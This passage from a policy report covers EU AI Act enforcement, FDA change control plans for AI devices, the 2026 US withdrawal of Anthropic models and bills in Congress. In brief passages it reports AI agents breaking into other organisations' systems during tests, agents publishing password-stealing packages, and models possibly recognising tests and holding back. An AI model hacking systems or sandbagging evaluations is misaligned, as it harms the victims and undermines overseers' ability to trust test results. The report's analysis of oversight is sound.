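They would prefer to regulate companies, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing. A company that spends several billion euros a year on AI is probably near the frontier however it trains its models. The duties would then also cover its unreleased models, its research secrets and its defences against sabotage by insiders. A spending trigger would also need updating, but inflation and growing budgets are easier to track than changes in training methods. It could miss a small company that copies or improves on a frontier model cheaply, which a model-based rule has a better chance of catching. A combined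 rule seems best, in which company size determines who must report and assess risks, and evidence of capability determines which models need stronger safeguards. California already combines revenue and computation thresholds.

### Enforcement against model providers

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

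The European Commission can insist on much more access than the British institute can. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including everything the company's own employees can see. It can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file. These protections will delay any fine, but a company facing a penalty of hundreds of millions of euros should have them.

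The AI Office has few people to use these powers. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, far fewer than the British institute's technical team. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions about how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not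 answer can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that one.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the main targets because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and it has not announced a fine.

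The Commission may not have jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both companies' incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests a reason the exemption might not apply to OpenAI's. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. This basis for jurisdiction is narrow, and the Act might not apply at all to a similar attack that involved only unreleased models.

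The duty to report serious incidents has a related flaw. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models. The hack hurt nobody and damaged nothing physical, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI accepted their reading and reported the hack to the AI Office, while California's law did not require a report. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some built to steal passwords.

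### A ban in eleven months

The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI "nudifier" apps, and the EU put that ban into effect far more quickly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. In early January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, with getting the ban into the law. It has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal.

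According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the AI Act's new ban prohibits selling or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers any system that generates child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

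The ban was easier to pass because the harm was obvious, the victims could speak for themselves, and hardly anyone would defend the product in public. The maker of a nudification app also needed no technical standard to know that the app was illegal. Providers of general image generators will find it harder to know whether they comply, because they must have adequate safeguards against such images, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and "adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate". The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, 2026, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*).

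Legislators therefore accepted unfinished guidance for the ban but postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were unfinished. The difference is partly reasonable, because a high-risk system must meet a long list of requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and without standards thousands of companies would have had to interpret them alone. But political will also mattered, since few voters had seen news coverage of biased credit scores.

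### Whether the Act can respond to change

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that the EU has built a regulatory system that can "detect but not respond". For *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), he compared eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for adapting to change. He found plenty of reviews and monitoring, but little that obliges anyone to act on the results. In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. National authorities may notice a new harm first, but they can only advise. Schrepel wants regulators to receive data continuously and several bodies to be able to trigger a review, an approach known as adaptive regulation.

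Some of his details are wrong. He writes that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list but cannot remove them, although the Act lets it do both. He also says that the Commission "may" propose changes when technology changes, but the Act's wording is "shall, if necessary", which still leaves the Commission to judge what is necessary. A larger limitation is that he assessed what the laws contain, before the AI Office had any power to enforce the Act.

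Defenders of the Act would reply that a statute lasts longer if it does not depend on a particular technology. The 2021 draft listed the techniques that counted as AI, but legislators replaced the list with a general definition of a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. That definition covers today's agents without amendment. Duties such as human oversight also do not depend on how a model works. Where the Act needs a number or a list, the Commission can revise it through delegated powers. Emborg recommended broad delegated powers in 2023. She acknowledged that they reduce democratic legitimacy, but noted that the Parliament and the Council can block a change or revoke the power.

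This defence works better for the definition of AI than for the rest of the Act. The 2021 draft was fairly neutral about techniques, but it assumed that every system has an intended purpose, and ChatGPT had none. The definition of a serious incident mentions no technology, yet it still fits frontier models badly. Someone also has to turn general duties into specific requirements, and for high-risk systems this has taken longer than passing the law did. The delegated powers are of little use if the Commission is reluctant to use them. It has apparently left the threshold at the figure chosen in 2023, despite the changes in training methods since then.

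The events of 2026 partly contradict Schrepel. The EU amended the Act in eight months, banned a new kind of abuse in eleven, and questioned developers within weeks of gaining the power to do so. But the amendment and the ban came through ordinary legislation, and the Act's own adjustment mechanisms contributed little to either. The definition of an incident is the best example of the problem he criticises. The Commission's guidelines tried to correct the definition, which shows that it knew by July 2025 that the definition did not suit general-purpose models. Legislators did not change it when they reopened the Act soon afterwards.

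## Approving updates in advance: US rules for AI medical devices

The EU designed its AI Act so that parts of the law could change with the technology, whereas US medical device regulators mostly keep the rules fixed and agree in advance how a product may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the maker's expected updates and the tests each one must pass. The maker can then release those updates without seeking approval again.

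### Why updates are a problem

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that reads scans. Such software can improve when its maker retrains it on more images, and it can get worse without retraining as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

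A significant change normally requires a new submission. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its software every quarter would therefore get permission for one version about when the next was ready.

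Reviewing frequent updates would also overwhelm FDA. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026, and FDA says the list is incomplete. If every listed device were updated quarterly, FDA would have to review about 6,500 updates a year, whereas it authorised only about 800 AI devices in the three years from 2023 to 2025. Companies usually avoid these reviews by freezing the model. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after approval, notes that devices on the market are generally locked.

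### What a plan contains

FDA proposed change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into law 44 months later, on 29 December 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan FDA has approved.

The final guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), took another two years. FDA revised it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). But FDA was already approving plans by September 2023, when the guidance was still a draft. The EU, by contrast, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI because the technical standards were unfinished.

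A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or supporting another model of scanner. It should also state how often the company expects to update the device and whether the software will install updates automatically.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change. This covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and how the company will tell users.
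3. An assessment of the effects, including the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the company can test. If a new version fails its tests, the company should record the failure and not release that version. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device. FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop the company from selling it, but does not appear to have announced any such case.

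The company runs the tests itself and keeps the results in its own records. FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, so it checks the method once and relies on the company to apply it honestly. New York similarly relies on employers under its hiring law, but FDA has much stronger penalties.

The statute also requires a competitor that wants to show equivalence to compare its device with the version FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a series of updates that FDA had never examined could become the standard for everyone else, and devices across the market could gradually get worse.

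### A plan for an X-ray reader

One of FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented. The original version catches 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and leaves 88% of well-placed tubes unflagged (its specificity). Its maker wants to retrain it every quarter.

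| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain every quarter on new X-rays from the same kinds of patient and machine |
| Test set | 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them with a misplaced tube, from hospitals that supplied no training images |
| Minimum sensitivity | 87%, or 174 of the 200 misplaced tubes |
| Minimum specificity | 85%, or 680 of the 800 well-placed tubes |
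| Rollback | Restore the previous version if the software catches fewer than 85 of the last 100 misplaced tubes that radiologists confirm in use |

Suppose the spring version catches 178 misplaced tubes and correctly clears 696 well-placed ones. Its sensitivity is 89% and its specificity 87%, so the company can release it. The summer version catches only 172, or 86%, so the company has to keep the spring version in use, even if the summer version's specificity has risen to 95%.

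Keeping the minimums the same is important. If the plan only required each version to come within three percentage points of the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% in four updates without any of them failing. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which prevents this.

A version can still pass a test on 200 misplaced tubes by luck. One with a true sensitivity of 84% has about a 14% chance of catching 174 or more. If the company tried four such versions, each on a fresh set of X-rays, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 46%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test set.

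The rollback rule can also trigger when it shouldn't or fail to trigger when it should. If the software still catches 90% of misplaced tubes in use, any given 100 cases have about a 4% chance of triggering the rule. If sensitivity has dropped to 80%, the chance is about 87%. FDA asks companies whether they will have such a rule but does not require one.

Now suppose the company uses the same X-rays to train the software to spot a collapsed lung, and the software does so just as accurately. FDA gives this as an example of a change outside the plan. The company needs a new submission because the plan has no method for testing the new ability and FDA has never considered what would happen if the software got it wrong.

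### Few plans, and little monitoring

Most companies have not used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Of those plans, 90% listed the changes and 83% included a protocol, but only 72% had all the elements FDA recommends. The researchers worked from FDA's databases, so some of the missing elements may exist in confidential submissions.

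Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers have yet to be identified. One likely barrier is that a plan can cover only the changes a company foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European device law, says that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them. Some companies may also not want to retrain their software. The low use doesn't prove that the method has failed, but it leaves regulators little experience to judge it by.

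One documented update involved Fibresolve, which reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, used its plan to add a second version that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version caught 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188.

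These gains are small and could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one. The 30% minimum may be acceptable for a tool that doctors use alongside other evidence, but it shows that a plan's strictness depends on the thresholds FDA accepts.

Monitoring after approval is weaker than testing before it. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, but *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so FDA's database cannot reveal it. Medical Device Network reported in 2025 that FDA had acknowledged that companies mostly test their devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. A change plan can fill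 part of this gap because it must describe how the company will monitor its updates, but only about one in twenty recent devices has one.

Even so, other regulators have taken up the idea. Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, supports change plans in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, although British device law does not yet provide for them. The EU's AI Act already allows them, and a proposed reform would add them to EU device law.

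### Adaptive regulation and automatic triggers

Change plans are a small example of adaptive regulation, in which a rule states in advance what officials will measure, when they will review the results and what will trigger a change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies because officials can revise a rule as they learn. The paper draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a technology. It adds that some risks are extreme but unlikely, and that companies may find ways around a rule. Change plans are less useful for either problem, because a quarterly accuracy test mostly finds common errors.

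According to *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026), an adaptive law needs a way for officials to observe how it works in practice, triggers that determine when an observation should lead to a change, a clear procedure for making the change, and institutions that learn from the results. The FDA's plans have good triggers and a clear procedure, but the monitoring is patchy. The AI Act, by contrast, sets dates for reviews but does not specify any results that would oblige anyone to act.

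Schrepel also acknowledges a serious problem with letting officials rewrite rules whenever the technology changes. Companies cannot know what the law requires, and officials can treat them arbitrarily. A change plan mostly avoids this because FDA and the company settle the terms beforehand. But the plan lets only the product change, so it cannot help when the rule itself is wrong.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures also settle terms in advance, by passing contingent statutes that take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, heavy job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich. Other rules would work on a sliding scale, with access to AI models for medical research tightening as the models became more powerful. Legislators would not have to agree on which future was likely, and companies would know the consequences in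 advance.

A contingent statute would remove most of the delay in deciding, because the legislature would have made its decision before the event. US law has done something similar since 1970, automatically extending unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes set levels. This works because the government publishes unemployment figures that nearly everyone accepts. No measure of AI is as widely accepted, and developers could train their models to score just above or below a benchmark that triggered a law. Legislators also have to describe the event correctly years in advance. California's definition of a critical safety incident is a trigger of this kind, and the Hugging Face hack did not meet it.

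### General-purpose models

A change plan works for the X-ray reader because the software has one purpose, an agreed measure of success and fairly predictable errors. People use the same general-purpose model to write code, summarise medical notes and plan holidays, so no pair of numbers sums up its performance, and an update can improve one use while harming another. In FDA's example, the company chose to teach its software about collapsed lungs, but a frontier model can acquire a comparable ability without anyone intending it.

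On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions on matters such as testing, monitoring and AI agents, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). FDA has traditionally relied on tests with a representative sample of inputs and outputs. It warned that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

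Many of these devices run on another company's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the device maker may not know how that company trained the model or what it has changed. A device maker cannot list future changes that another company will decide. FDA has asked whether model developers should give it technical files directly, but it has not proposed a policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. By early November, FDA had received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice (RAPS's *GenAI*).

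The best way to adapt the method is for the plan to cover only named dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set a limit for each of a few abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected network without human help, and specify the tests. It would not have to define good performance at everything. A developer could release any update that stayed below the limits but would need a new review for one that crossed them.

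OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already made voluntary promises of this kind, called if-then commitments, to apply certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability. Skladany considers them insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough. A statute could fix these problems by requiring every frontier developer to have its plan approved and to follow it.

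The British institute's tests suggest how such a plan could work for hacking. Suppose the limit was one success in ten attempts on its Zero Energy network, with the model's safeguards off. Under this part of the plan, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke in. GPT-6 Astra would have needed a new review because it broke in on every completed run. The plan would also have to provide for harder tests as models outgrew the old ones.

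Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. X-ray software that catches 178 misplaced tubes can clearly find them. A model that fails to break into a network may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens or recognised the test and held back. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, because n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

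A list of named capabilities also misses any danger that nobody has thought of. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report unexpected abilities and suspending a plan after a serious incident. Even then, a plan for released models would not have covered the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

For known dangers with reasonably good tests, though, a change plan could spare a regulator from reviewing every update and still give it a say when a model became much more dangerous. But a change plan has to be attached to an initial approval. Companies need FDA's permission to sell most AI medical devices, whereas no American statute requires similar permission for a general-purpose model.

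## Government power to stop a release: the June 2026 withdrawal and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, although no statute required Anthropic to get permission before releasing them. The Commerce Department used its power over exports, which let it act within days. Members of Congress have since put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models under rules written for AI. One would require release approval, meaning a developer may not release a model until a public authority, or a body it has authorised, agrees.

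### The June order and the withdrawal

Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. According to Bullock, this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking ability. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The agencies then had to design a framework in which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review.

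Under the executive order, the government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days, according to the forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The legal site Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed licensing by order anyway, because he would have needed a new or existing law that gave him the power.

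On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, which was more restricted. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Everyone lost access, probably because an online service can't easily tell foreign customers from American ones. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

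While they were offline, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, confirming on 26 June that only organisations the government had vetted would get them at first. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". The government had only requested the limit, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's approval. Also on 26 June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval.

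The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, lists what outsiders still did not know in October: which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test an unreleased American model only if the developer is free to provide it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

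### Fast, but without rules

The Commerce Department could act quickly because Congress had designed export control for emergencies. Under a 2018 statute, the department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Congress exempted most decisions under the statute from public consultation and ordinary court review. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The government decided on the Fable 5 ban, put it into effect and enforced it within three days of the model's launch.

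The legal basis was weak, however. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules "a strained fit". A model's future answers do not exist yet, and the department's own position is that "potential access" to such material is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

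A company that thinks such an action is unlawful can still bring a constitutional claim, but winning may take years, and Anthropic would have needed a ruling within days. In 1995 a mathematics student sued over export rules that kept him from publishing encryption software, and the appeals court did not rule in his favour until 1999.

Four protections were missing in June. The government had published no criteria, so a developer could not tell whether its next model would be allowed. It gave no detailed reasons that outsiders could check, and Anthropic had no quick appeal to an independent body. The government also treated companies unequally, since Anthropic lost two models completely while OpenAI could supply selected customers.

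The unequal treatment looked worse because the administration and Anthropic had been disputing limits on the military use of Claude for almost a year. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the ban was meant to hurt the company and calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". That motive is hard to prove, but without criteria or reasons, the government could not rebut the suspicion. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a wider "shadow AI policy", in which the administration intervenes in one company after another without clear rules.

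American aviation law shows that a government can act quickly in an emergency and still follow procedure. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, about as fast as Commerce acted against Fable 5. The FAA published its order, cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite data, and applied the order to every American airline that flew the aircraft. Anyone with a substantial interest could ask an appeals court to review the order.

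### Three bills

Congress started with a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025. Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed its director (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

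The draft drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws, and its two sponsors followed it in July with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, and would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would similarly give the government power to block unsafe models in return for overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*,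 2026).

By early December, the leading proposals no longer included that bargain. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills the next day, and the table follows its account.

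| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard applied | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
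| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | A model without approval stays off the market | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release; emergency orders to halt |
| Special liability rule | None mentioned | None mentioned | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
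| Time to effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The most important difference is what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government agrees to its release, so a slow regulator delays it. Under a power to block, a developer can release a model unless an official steps in, so a dangerous model could reach the public before a slow regulator acts.

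Because FRONTIER sets no binding standards, it avoids the risk that they will go out of date. But it would give officials less guidance on which models are too dangerous, and companies would again struggle to predict officials' decisions. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory standards. SAFE would meet that demand, but FRONTIER would not.

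SAFE would also give companies due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its liability rule would help victims such as Hugging Face, which would presumably have had a claim against OpenAI. SAFE would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

SAFE's timetable is a weakness, though, because for most of the first 18 months the Secretary could issue emergency orders without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform them. This would be better than the June withdrawal because there would be a legal procedure, but the Secretary would still have to improvise a test for danger. If the four-month doubling trend continued, the tasks that models can complete would become about 23 times as long over those 18 months.

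None of the bills is likely to become law soon. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, about 32 months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

### What the developers asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals in June 2026, before the withdrawal. They agree that outsiders should test the most capable models before release, but they disagree about who should decide what happens after testing.

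OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test both the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, so the blueprint is a retreat from that position.

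Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz (2026)). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the FAA must certify. A qualified third party would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. The government could block a release only on those four grounds, with safeguards against favouritism. Two days after Anthropic proposed this power, the government blocked the company's models without those safeguards.

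Each company would benefit from its own plan. OpenAI would keep control over its releases, have a limit on how long it had to wait, and follow one set of rules instead of several. Anthropic already pays for a good deal of safety testing and would gain if its rivals had to do the same. It had also just filed to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike unpredictable bans. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted state laws to remain unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law.

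A plan can be sound even if it serves the company proposing it, but that self-interest is a reason to check whether the plan could ever restrict that company. Anthropic's plan could have stopped Fable 5, while OpenAI's had no power to stop any OpenAI model. Publicity from a bad evaluation would put some pressure on OpenAI, but it might not be enough if a rival was about to release something better.

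### Private verifiers

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to test or certify AI systems. The idea comes partly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it a regulatory market. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum risk that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon.
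2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve this result.
3. Each developer has to hire one of the licensed organisations.
4. The government inspects the organisations, repeats some of their tests, and suspends or withdraws the licence of one that does poor work.

This approach sensibly leaves politicians to decide how much risk the public should bear and specialists to decide how to measure it. The specialists can change a test without waiting for a new regulation, and verifiers that find cheaper or more accurate methods should win more business. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that supports the approach, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing "perfect rules and freezing them in place" will not work.

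But a developer may prefer a lenient verifier to an accurate one. New York State has long licensed private garages to test car emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a study by Bennett, Pierce and colleagues of 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Garages also tended to lose customers whose cars they failed. The problem is probably worse for AI because there are only a few frontier developers. A verifier that fails a frontier model might lose a fifth of its income, while a garage that fails a car risks losing only one of its many customers.

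Becker's condition for deterrence gives a rough idea of how strict the inspections would have to be. Suppose a client is worth $5 million to a verifier, and the government retests one approval in ten and always spots a bad one. Leniency is profitable unless getting caught costs the verifier more than $50 million. A verifier that earns a profit of $4 million a year would have to value its licence at more than 12 years' profit for the threat of losing it to deter leniency. If the government retested half of the approvals, the threshold would fall to $10 million, or two and a half years' profit. But the government would then need many of the experts it was supposed to avoid hiring by using private verifiers.

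The government could also assign verifiers to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors to factories. Developers could not then choose a lenient verifier, but verifiers would have less reason to improve their methods. Khan doubts that a private market is necessary. With only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry. This seems right for the next few years, provided the government can hire enough testers. A market makes more sense if the number of developers grows.

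### Forty releases and four teams

Whoever does the testing, a power to stop releases depends on having enough people to use it. Suppose developers make 40 releases a year that need testing, and each test takes one team six weeks. That is 40 × 6 = 240 team-weeks of work. Four teams working all year supply 4 × 52 = 208 team-weeks, which is 32 too few, so about five releases go untested.

| Situation | Team-weeks needed | Team-weeks available | Releases left untested |
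|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, 40 releases | 240 | 208 | About 5 |
| Teams spend a fifth of their time building new tests | 240 | 166 | About 12 |
| Releases rise to 60 | 360 | 208 | About 25 |
| The regulator hires a fifth team, with 40 releases | 240 | 260 | None |

The second row is more realistic because old tests stop being useful as models improve. Britain's institute found this with its hardest test network.

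If the law allows a model's release once the deadline passes, as OpenAI proposed, about five untested models a year reach the public in the basic example. The number could be higher because companies often release models close together to keep up with one another. With a 30-day deadline, four teams have about 17 team-weeks, which is not enough for three tests even if they share the work perfectly. If ten models arrived at the start of the same month, at least eight would be released without a complete test. A developer with something to hide could also wait for a busy month or answer the testers' questions slowly. The law could prevent the second tactic by pausing the deadline while the regulator waits for an answer.

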